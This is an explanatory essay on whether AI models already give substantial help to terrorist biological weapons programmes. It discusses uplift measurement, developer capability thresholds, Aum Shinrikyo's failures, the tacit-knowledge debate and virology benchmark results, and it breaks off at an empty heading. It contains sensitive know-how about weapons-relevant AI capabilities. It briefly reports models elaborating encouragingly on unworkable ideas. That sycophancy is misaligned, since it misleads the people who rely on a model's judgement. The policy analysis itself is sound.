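# Whether AI systems already give substantial help to terrorist biological weapons programmes

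## What "substantial help" to terrorists would mean

Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins used deliberately to cause disease or death. Several states ran large biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but terrorists have rarely used such weapons. Since about 2023, AI developers, biosecurity researchers and governments have argued over whether large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could change that by giving would-be attackers scientific skill they would otherwise lack. Some researchers and developers think the most capable models already do this, or soon will. Others answer that no test has shown it, and that no terrorist group is known to have gained such skill from AI.

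This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Help" may mean a better answer to a virology question or a finished weapon, and "terrorist" may mean a person acting alone or an organisation with money and trained staff. People who use different meanings can draw opposite conclusions from the same test result.

### The argument in steps

The best-known recent statement of the worry comes from Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he put on his personal blog in January 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he is warning about a product of the kind he sells. Fortune (2026) put the essay at 20,000 words and pointed out that he had been worried about AI and biological weapons for years. His argument comes down to four steps:

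1. Some people want to kill very large numbers of other people.
2. Few of those people have the skill to make a biological weapon.
3. A capable AI system supplies skill to anyone who can use it.
4. So more of the people who want mass death could bring it about.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei as saying that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He fears that there may be many such people and that, if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he says that a trained virologist, by contrast, is "unlikely to have this motivation". He also worries that AI might let people who already have the expertise do more damage than they could before.

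The claim that an attack will happen "sooner or later" is about small yearly chances that add up. If, for illustration, the chance of a successful attack were 1% in any one year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A small rise in the yearly chance therefore matters more than it first seems, if it persists.

The first three steps are empirical claims about how many people want mass death, how many of them could already make a weapon, and how much skill a given AI system passes on. The conclusion also depends on a fourth empirical claim, that lack of skill is what stops these people. If they would still fail because they lacked a laboratory or materials, or because the police found them first, extra skill would change little. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has written that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though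 not an absolute one.

The obvious evidence against Amodei is that biological attacks are rare. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that people with the skill to carry out an attack do not necessarily want to.

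Amodei can accept that conclusion, because his argument already assumes that few people have both the skill and the malice to carry out an attack. The figure does not show why attacks are so rare. Perhaps many biologists could mount one and almost none of them want to, in which case giving their skill to a different and angrier set of people would be dangerous. Or perhaps a doctorate is not nearly enough to make a weapon, in which case an AI system that gave everyone the knowledge of a doctoral graduate would not be enough either. Both explanations predict few attacks, so to tell which is right, researchers have to test directly what people can do with and without AI.

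### Uplift as a ratio and as a gain

Researchers define "uplift" as how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would have found anyway, so uplift would be close to zero however alarming the chatbot's answers looked. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting all the information in one synthesised answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Both claims are guesses, but uplift can be measured.

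In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 100 people succeed at a task using only the internet, and 7 of another 100, otherwise similar, succeed using the internet and an AI system. The uplift as a ratio is 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4, so success was 40% more common with AI. The uplift as a gain is 7 − 5 = 2 more successes per 100 people. Both figures are correct, and a headline writer could choose either "AI raises success by 40%" or "AI makes no difference to 98 people in 100".

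How the ratio relates to the gain depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 50 people in 100 succeed with the internet and 70 with AI, the ratio is still 1.4, but the gain is now 20 in 100. If 1 person in 10,000 succeeds with the internet and 5 with AI, the ratio is 5, but the gain is only 4 in 10,000. The ratio also cannot exceed 4 if 25 people in 100 succeed without AI, because success stops at 100%. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

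Whether the ratio or the gain is the better measure of "substantial" help depends on the question. The ratio shows by what factor AI multiplies an existing danger, if the number of attempts stays the same. Estimating the number of extra attacks requires both the gain in the chance of success and the number of people who try. A gain of 2 in 100 means 20 additional successes if a thousand people try, and most likely none if three do.

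AI could also change how many people try, which a trial with recruited volunteers cannot detect. Suppose that 100 people would make an attempt without AI and 150 with it, and that their success rates are the 5% and 7% of the invented trial. Expected successes would then more than double, from 5 to 10.5, although each person would be only 1.4 times as likely to succeed. A trial can also overstate AI's effect if the organisers give every volunteer a working laboratory, because a real attacker would have to obtain one.

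Random variation also makes a study's result uncertain, and researchers express this uncertainty as an interval around the result. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions the researchers made before they saw the data.

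For the invented trial, the standard 95% confidence interval on the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 4.3, so the result would be compatible with an AI system that halves people's chances and with one that quadruples them. When a task is so hard that few people succeed, even a trial with 200 participants gives a very imprecise estimate.

### Four questions behind the word "crossed"

Much of the public argument is about whether some model has "crossed" a threshold, meaning a stated level of capability at which a developer or government considers stronger protection necessary. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". Asking whether a model has crossed a threshold combines at least four separate questions.

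What counts as substantial help depends on who receives it. A lone novice, a person with little or no laboratory experience, starts from almost nothing and could gain a lot from patient explanation. An organised group can divide the labour and hire people. A trained expert already knows most of what a chatbot could explain, so help for an expert has to mean faster or more original research. A state can employ experts. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he had the chance, but the answer would be weak evidence of what a well-funded group would do.

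Terrorists could seek help with a toxin, a known pathogen or an engineered pandemic pathogen. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces, and it harms only the people exposed to it. A known pathogen is a disease agent that scientists have already described, and it may or may not spread from person to person. An engineered pandemic pathogen would be one that somebody had altered or designed to spread widely. The harm these agents could cause differs enormously in scale. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as "severe harm", whereas COVID-19 killed about seven million.

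Whether AI gives substantial help depends partly on which system is meant. Developers sell their models with safeguards that keep dangerous abilities from users: refusals, automatic filters (known as classifiers), monitoring and account bans. The same model without safeguards may be far more useful to an attacker, and developers often test it in that state to learn the worst case. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's monitoring.

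Biological design tools are a different kind of software, which predicts protein structures or the effects of mutations. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. These tools are hard for outsiders to use, and Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, found AlphaFold's output difficult to follow. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects chatbots to run such tools for their users within a few years. If they do, testing a chatbot alone would understate what it can do with these tools.

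The weakest evidence of substantial help is that AI improves people's answers to questions. Evidence that it improves their plans is stronger, and evidence that it helps them succeed at physical laboratory work is stronger still. The difference matters because a project can require success at several stages. If a project has four stages and a person has an independent 50% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If AI raises the chance for one stage to 75%, the chance of finishing rises to about 9%, which is 1.5 times as high. If AI raises all four to 75%, it rises to about 32%, which is five times as high. But if the chance of completing one stage stays near zero because it depends on practical skill that text does not convey, the chance of finishing also stays near zero, however good the answers about the other three. A test of a single stage cannot distinguish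 between these cases.

### The two thresholds in the developers' wording

Anthropic and OpenAI each define two thresholds for AI help with biological weapons, and the pairs are similar enough that people treat them as equivalent. The lower threshold concerns helping people with basic training make known types of weapon, and the higher one concerns helping experts or well-resourced groups make new types.

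Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, sets the lower threshold, called CB-1, at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The help must cover both making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploying it. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's published test results, records the threshold as "likely crossed" by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview.

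A model reaches High, the lower threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what those actors could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, including people who have done laboratory work.

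To meet Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team could then take a project from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

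A model reaches OpenAI's equivalent level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention", even if the agent is a known, regulated one.

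| | Anthropic, CB-1 (lower) | OpenAI, High (lower) | Anthropic, CB-2 (higher) | OpenAI, Critical (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with, for example, a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A well-resourced team | An expert, or no person at all |
| Towards what | A weapon with catastrophic potential | A known biological or chemical threat | A novel weapon, COVID-19 scale or worse | A novel threat; also a regulated agent if no person is involved |
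| What counts as help | Making or obtaining it, and deploying it | Creating it | The whole project, design to deployment | Developing it, or completing the process unaided |
| Compared with | Not stated | The tools of 2021 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Not stated |

OpenAI compares new models with a fixed 2021 baseline, which measures the combined effect of all AI progress since then. A new model could therefore meet the High threshold while giving a novice nothing that last year's model did not. The same model could show only a small uplift in a trial that compares it with today's internet, because that trial measures what the model adds now.

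None of the four definitions gives a number for how much help is enough. "Significantly" and "meaningful" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase, and neither company's definition specifies which. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. All four definitions also describe real weapons, whereas a question set or a written plan only shows how well a model does on paper, so somebody has to judge how much those results indicate about help with a real weapon.

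Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds by what a model can do and deal with safeguards separately. Anthropic describes the original idea as an "if-then" commitment, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it judges that its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Whether AI systems already help terrorists depends on what terrorists can get, and if the safeguards work, a model can cross the lower threshold while the version on sale gives them very little help.

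In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold that concerned the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A later version referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and in May 2026 the company adopted the current wording about replacing scarce specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that the change is a clarification, and that earlier arguments that a model fell short of the old threshold would also show that it falls short of the new one. This would hold if the new threshold is at least as high as the old one, but a model might still have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one.

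OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. In May 2026 the company still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined years earlier.

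## Aum Shinrikyo's failed programme and the dispute over practical skill

The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, comes closest to showing whether biological attacks are rare because groups lack the will or because they lack the skill. The sect's leader wanted mass death and had the money, buildings and science graduates to pursue it. In the early 1990s the sect tried repeatedly to make and release biological weapons, and failed. When it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, instead.

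Sceptics question whether any other terrorist group could develop a working biological weapon if Aum could not. Whether their doubt is justified depends on why the sect failed and how much laboratory skill a person can learn from text.

### A rich sect that wanted the end of the world

Aum began as a peaceful group interested in yoga, massage and alternative medicine, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the sect would bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Jesus Christ. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* traces Aum's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to this belief. The sect hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it also looked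 for a device that could cause earthquakes.

The Aum sect had tens of thousands of followers, who gave it hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited among the best students in Japan. Peter Bergen, who has written about terrorism for decades, describes these resources in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, West Point.

In late June 1993, residents near Aum's Tokyo headquarters complained to local authorities about a foul smell. Officials noted a mist coming from the roof and took a sample from the building's exterior. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why COVID probably hasn’t helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), Aum members admitted after the subway attack that the smell had come from an attempt to spread anthrax. There is no record that anyone fell ill from it.

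In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Efforts*, Bleek calls Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state one uncovered so far. He knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread such a weapon through the air, the American anthrax letters of 2001. He also finds that failure did not deter the sect, and that it grew bolder because its earlier actions had no consequences. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

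### Why the programme failed

The best-known study of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, with Sageman, Yuki, Hough and other colleagues. Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich drew on it and on interviews with former members for an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security site, on 20 November 2026. Vladimir Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and bioterrorism", 2026) retells their argument at length in Russian. Much of the explanation for the programme's failure concerns who did the work and who made the decisions.

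Seiichi Endo ran the biological programme because he had studied veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate in virology, which he did not finish. But Aum worked mainly with bacteria and their toxins, so even its chief biologist was outside his field. Endo gave important tasks to members with no training in biology. Members also took on engineering work they lacked the skills for, because they were short of time and afraid of discovery.

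The sect's organisation made this worse. Because the programme was secret, members who needed advice could not consult people who might have given it. Aum's hierarchy gave technical decisions to men who did not know enough to make them. Rivalry among members also encouraged them to push projects forward before anybody had checked them properly.

Aum had biologists, but that is a poor guide to what the sect could do, because a biological weapons programme needs several sciences and several kinds of engineering, and no one person is likely to know them all. Al-Qaeda had a similar problem. Its leaders hoped that recruiting a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest route to a biological programme, and they found a microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. He complained that he lacked resources, staff and time, and he was not prepared to do any of the laboratory work himself.

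Under the same leader, Aum had some success with sarin but failed with biological weapons. The comparison cannot show how much of this difference arose because biology is harder than chemistry, since the men's expertise also differed. Masami Tsuchiya, the sect's leading chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry and was working in his own field, while Endo was working outside his.

NTI's essay attributes Aum's struggles as much to "its often bungling approach" as to the inherent difficulty of using biological weapons. It warns that future groups may be less inept, though many would face the same challenges.

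### What sceptics conclude from the record

Marshall and Juelich say that police officers and security specialists have repeatedly told them the warnings must be exaggerated, because Aum was as well placed as any terrorist group could be and still failed. Bergen's CTC Sentinel article supplies much of the history behind this scepticism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in the Bush administration became preoccupied with terrorists who might acquire weapons of mass destruction, and Vice-President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The United States invaded Iraq partly because of that fear. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

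The weapons terrorists used in those years were crude. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bomb-makers told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, were killing the victims. Islamic State, its successor, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, yet it never built an effective programme. Bergen also lists three men, in Britain, Germany and India, who tried to make the poison ricin or were caught with material for it, but none of them deployed it.

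Terrorists who want to kill many people also have easier methods. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist with access to secure laboratories, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters killed. Bergen offers this comparison as a reason why terrorists stay with guns and vehicles. The comparison is weaker evidence of what a biologist could do if he wanted a massacre, because some of the anthrax letters told their recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

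Other sceptics object to how experts discuss the subject. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that conversations about unconventional weapons have become "so fantastical" that they distort policy. They argue that planners can imagine almost any attack, but that this alone does not make it likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to help with propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than to transform terrorism overnight. But he and Daniel Byman have also described terrorists as "often capable adopters" of technology that others have developed, and chatbots are technology of that kind.

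Most of the cases in Bergen's history are chemical, so it offers less evidence about biological weapons than its length suggests. He still thinks that terrorists, many of whom are well educated, will "likely be able to create pathogens" with AI and synthetic biology. He and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and that more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, with engineering the most popular. But Endo's difficulties suggest that a degree in the wrong subject helps much less than these figures imply.

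Bergen takes the new warnings more seriously than those of the Bush years mainly because they come from the leaders of AI companies and not from politicians. This isn't a very good reason. Those leaders know a great deal about their models, but their work doesn't make them experts on terrorist groups, and a misjudgement about terrorists and their sponsors led to the war in Iraq.

### How much one failure can show

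Aum is the most famous case in the field, but a single failure is weak evidence about a group's chances. Suppose that one analyst gives a group with Aum's resources a 50% chance of success and another gives it 10%. Failure is 1.8 times as likely under the second estimate (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so somebody who began undecided between the two should now give the second about a 64% chance of being right, a modest shift from 50%. Aum's repeated attempts do not count as separate trials, because the same people made them under the same leader and with the same faults.

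A better argument for the sceptics is that Aum's faults may be normal for groups of its kind. Any illegal weapons programme has to be secret, and secrecy helped cut Aum's members off from expertise. A group that wants to end the world is also likely to have a leader whom nobody can contradict. If these faults are normal, the next group with similar aims would probably have them too. The sceptics need this claim, because otherwise a better-run group with the same money might succeed, with or without AI.

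Marshall and Juelich accept that making a biological weapon is hard and that Aum met real scientific obstacles. They reply, in Ovchinsky's account, that AI could help with both technical and organisational problems, so governments can no longer treat the failures of well-funded groups as proof that the next one will fail. The stronger part of their argument concerns expertise. Aum lacked knowledge in particular fields, and a group with the same gaps today could put its questions to an AI model instead of having to find, recruit and trust a specialist in each field. AI models already do better than human experts on some written tests of rare biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

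AI would help less with the group's organisational problems. A member who cannot consult a colleague because of secrecy can partly make up for it by consulting a chatbot, though a company may be monitoring the conversation unless the group runs an open-weight model itself. Hierarchy is harder to fix, because a leader who overrules his scientists can also overrule a chatbot, or the chatbot may agree with him. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Anthropic's own evaluators found its models often elaborated encouragingly on unworkable ideas proposed by experts. A model that did this would have been a very poor adviser for Asahara. Rivalry between members would also persist, since better information doesn't change what people gain by claiming early success.

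However, Juelich has interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, who described specialised units that use AI to answer difficult questions and pass on instructions. This shows that a violent organisation can build AI into its routines. None of the work they described involved biological weapons, though, and improving an existing method of attack is a different problem from starting a scientific programme.

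Marshall and Juelich's claim is therefore right in its cautious form, which is that Aum's failure does not predict the failure of a group with AI. That would have been nearly right even before AI, because one case can show so little. A stronger claim, that Aum would have succeeded with AI, has little support.

### The gap between theory and practice

Virologists also have a reason for doubt that does not depend on Aum. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes far more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A researcher has to understand why one delicate experiment failed and what to change in the next, and cannot learn this from a textbook alone.

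Scholars call such practical skill "tacit knowledge", which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. Many people who doubt that chatbots matter much assume that a novice would fail without it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who recorded oral histories of Cold War biological weapons programmes, adds that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad, while experts who could tell have less need of it. If she is right, a model that is correct nine times out of ten may be much less useful to a novice than one would expect from that figure, because the novice doesn't know which answers are wrong. This problem shrinks as models make fewer errors, and it shrinks faster if users can quickly see that a step has gone wrong.

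A similar gap exists in chemistry. In 2022 a drug-discovery model generated thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours, which caused considerable alarm. Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted in CTC Sentinel, pointed out that a list of chemicals does not show that anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective.

### Brent and McKelvey's case against relying on tacit knowledge

The clearest statement of the opposite view is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper published on 31 December 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation. Brent and McKelvey (2025) claim that models already on sale are "capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They think that developers are too easily reassured, partly because they assume a novice would lack tacit knowledge, and that this false sense of security makes the use of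 such weapons more likely.

Brent and McKelvey use historical examples to challenge the assumption that this practical skill cannot be taught in words. Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist, carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb. He killed 77 people in July 2011, eight of them with the bomb. Brent and McKelvey also point to earlier efforts by scientists to document how they produce contagious viruses. From these examples they list what makes a technical project succeed. They argue that language models can describe these elements in words, which would mean that most of the skill that seems unteachable had simply not been written down.

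To test this, they asked three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate.

Brent and McKelvey also criticise the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use to measure biological risk. A benchmark of separate questions can miss whether a model can guide somebody through a whole project. The two want new benchmarks that break a project into its tasks and check whether the model helps with each element of success. Developers could use the results to adjust a model before release, although Brent and McKelvey accept that better tests may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

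This criticism is persuasive up to a point, because evaluators who decide in advance that written help cannot matter will not be worried by any written answer. But the charge of complacency was already partly out of date when the paper appeared. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

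The larger problem is that the conclusion goes beyond what was tested. Brent is a biologist, and experts know what to ask a model next and can recognise a wrong answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects novices to lack these abilities. Conversations with a model also don't measure uplift, since they have no comparison group. Making a weapon takes more than accurate guidance on one task, and Hindustan Times notes that no study has assessed whether AI could help somebody sustain production for long enough to make a weapon at scale.

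The dialogues do show that a model's text can contain at least some expert knowledge. This counts against the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which holds that the important parts of that knowledge can't be written down at all. One of the three models, Llama 3.1, is open-weight, so its developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Brent and McKelvey do not think knowledge is the only obstacle. In a passage written with Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and quoted in Unpublished's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, they grant that some people cannot get into the right laboratories or facilities. But they say "those barriers are falling apart" as technology advances. This claim concerns equipment and access as well as AI, so conversations with chatbots cannot test it.

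### What one self-taught attacker can show

Breivik's bomb disproves the absolute claim that nobody can do difficult and dangerous technical work without a teacher at his side, but one example cannot show how often self-taught people succeed. Brent and McKelvey chose a man who is famous because his bomb worked, and people who gave up, or whom the police arrested early, rarely become case studies. To estimate the next self-taught attacker's chances, a researcher would need to know how many people have tried. Bergen's history includes three failed ricin cases, but they ended in arrests, so they do not show what the men could have done with more time.

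The analogy with Breivik also requires a step from chemistry to biology. Living material varies and can die, and a person may not find out for some time that an experiment has failed, or why. Aum's record fits the view that success in chemistry does not carry over to biology, although different people worked in each field. A defender of the analogy could fairly answer that Breivik's chemistry also took practical skills, which he learned alone. But the analogy then rests on general qualities such as patience and planning, and it is unclear how far those would take somebody in a virology laboratory.

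Breivik also acted eleven years before the release of ChatGPT. Insofar as his case shows that a determined person can succeed from written sources, it is weaker evidence that AI is necessary. Because Breivik was unusually persistent, Brent and McKelvey's argument also needs the claim that a less persistent person might get as far as he did with a model that can answer questions as they come up and help when something fails. This is close to Amodei's fear about malicious but otherwise average people, but a study of Breivik can't confirm it because he had no such model.

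Demonstrations by experts can mislead in the same way. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* opens with a 2023 demonstration by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, and concludes that anyone with an internet connection can now "conceivably" create a weapon of mass destruction. Given Casagrande's expertise, his demonstration is poor evidence of what just anyone with an internet connection could put together.

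### Whether written guidance can replace practice

The dispute arises partly because the term "tacit knowledge" is so broad. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* with four colleagues from SecureBio, drawing on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They observe that the term can refer to any know-how that any experiment requires, from a steady hand to the judgement of a virologist with decades of practice. There is no reason to expect AI to affect both equally.

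Manual skill takes practice, even if a model can describe a movement and perhaps comment on a photograph of the result. AI can help more with diagnosis, which Imperiale emphasises, because unlike a textbook, a chatbot can ask what went wrong and suggest a cause, rightly or wrongly. His point about textbooks may therefore be correct and still apply less to language models. Aum also lacked the skill of running a team in secret, which has little to do with manual skill or diagnosis.

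Jia and her colleagues argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals therefore risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence. If basic skills are enough, the sceptics face a serious objection, because universities teach those skills to large numbers of students every year. But AI would also have less to add, since people could learn the skills without it. People worry most about weapons based on engineered pathogens, which Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* describes as "unproven" and of unclear feasibility.

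The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Inexperience can stop most novices today and still be a poor safeguard for a government to rely on, because people can overcome it with practice. But practice takes time and materials, and it gives neighbours and the police more chances to notice.

Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, and he criticises biologists who dismiss the risk, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy. But he does not think AI can invent a wholly new virus, or that it lets anybody manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. In his view, even if AI could perfectly substitute for tacit knowledge,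 an attacker would still have the large practical problem of getting that access.

Marshall and Juelich object that Kaelber separates chatbots too sharply from specialised design tools, since a chatbot can now operate the tools for its user. Ovchinsky gives their example, in which Claude used five plain-language prompts and 12 design tools to find proteins that bind to scorpion toxins. Laboratory experiments confirmed that 17 of several hundred candidates worked. This shows that a person no longer needs to master each tool, but it has less bearing on tacit knowledge, because somebody still had to test the candidates in a laboratory.

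They also respond to the objection that AI has not yet helped much with laboratory work. They point out that the studies are few and small, and that developers release new models faster than researchers can test them. Both points are true, but they leave the size of the effect unknown. Researchers cannot measure it directly, because making the components of a real weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so they have to use harmless substitutes. A laboratory trial with 153 novices did so in 2025 and found no significant uplift. A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises, found that the advice was often wrong. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore probably not the only thing that held the novices back, and better models could give more accurate advice.

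## Virology tests and the trial of novices on paper tasks

Most of the evidence about what AI adds to biological skill comes from paper tasks, which people or models complete in text or on a computer, with no laboratory work. Paper tasks are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials, and researchers can repeat them when a new model comes out. In 2024 the results were mostly reassuring, but by early 2026 people with no biology training were using AI models to beat virologists on one of these tests.

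### The planning studies of 2024

In one of the first experiments, in 2023, Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students with no scientific training use chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. Soice's team thought the results suggested that language models would put pandemic-class agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the experiment lacked a critical baseline, because no group worked with the internet alone.

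RAND's researchers recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models, put them in teams, and randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The attack plans from teams with a model did not score significantly higher, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

OpenAI ran a larger study, with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates. Each worked alone to find the key information needed for a particular misuse scenario. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought even this might be an overstatement, because finding information is not the same as making a weapon.

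Critics on the other side objected to a correction OpenAI had applied, which changed which results counted as statistically significant. Researchers use such corrections because they often make many comparisons at once, and some will look significant by luck. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A correction raises the standard of evidence for each comparison, which makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss. That trade is sensible in most of science but more doubtful in a safety test, where missing a real danger may do more harm than a false alarm.

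Neither study was large enough to rule out a moderate effect. Developers have also long since surpassed the models that the participants used.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed this evidence in December 2024 and found it thin. They concluded that current models did not "pose an immediate risk" and that the available science did not support the popular concern. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers that would have to follow any new rules on biological risk. Their summary is slightly more reassuring than their table. They write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but one of those studies was Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which found "minor uplift" and did not give enough detail to tell whether it was significant.

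Peppin and colleagues' other argument has held up better. An attacker usually needs information early in a weapons project, and must still use it to produce a living agent, test the agent and release it. They knew of no experiment linking better information to success at these later stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

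### The Virology Capabilities Test

Questions with agreed answers are much easier to score than attack plans, because judges may disagree about whether a plan would work. In 2025 Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images. Each question describes a practical problem, and the person or model taking the test must pick all the correct statements from a list.

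Troubleshooting is a good subject for such a test because it depends heavily on practical knowledge. Michael Imperiale thinks nobody can learn this skill from a textbook alone. If models do well on these questions, at least part of the skill can be put into words.

Expert virologists score surprisingly low, averaging 22.2% according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

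One wrong judgement about one statement loses the whole question, so a score of 22% does not mean that virologists fail at four out of five problems in their own laboratories. This rule also means that small differences in judgement produce large differences in the score. If a question has five statements and an expert has an independent 74% chance of judging each one correctly, the expert will get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Somebody who tossed a coin for each statement would score about 3%.

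Models reached the experts' level quickly. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) said that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist. By the time Götting's team published the test, the leading reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialisms.

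### How Zhang and colleagues tested novices

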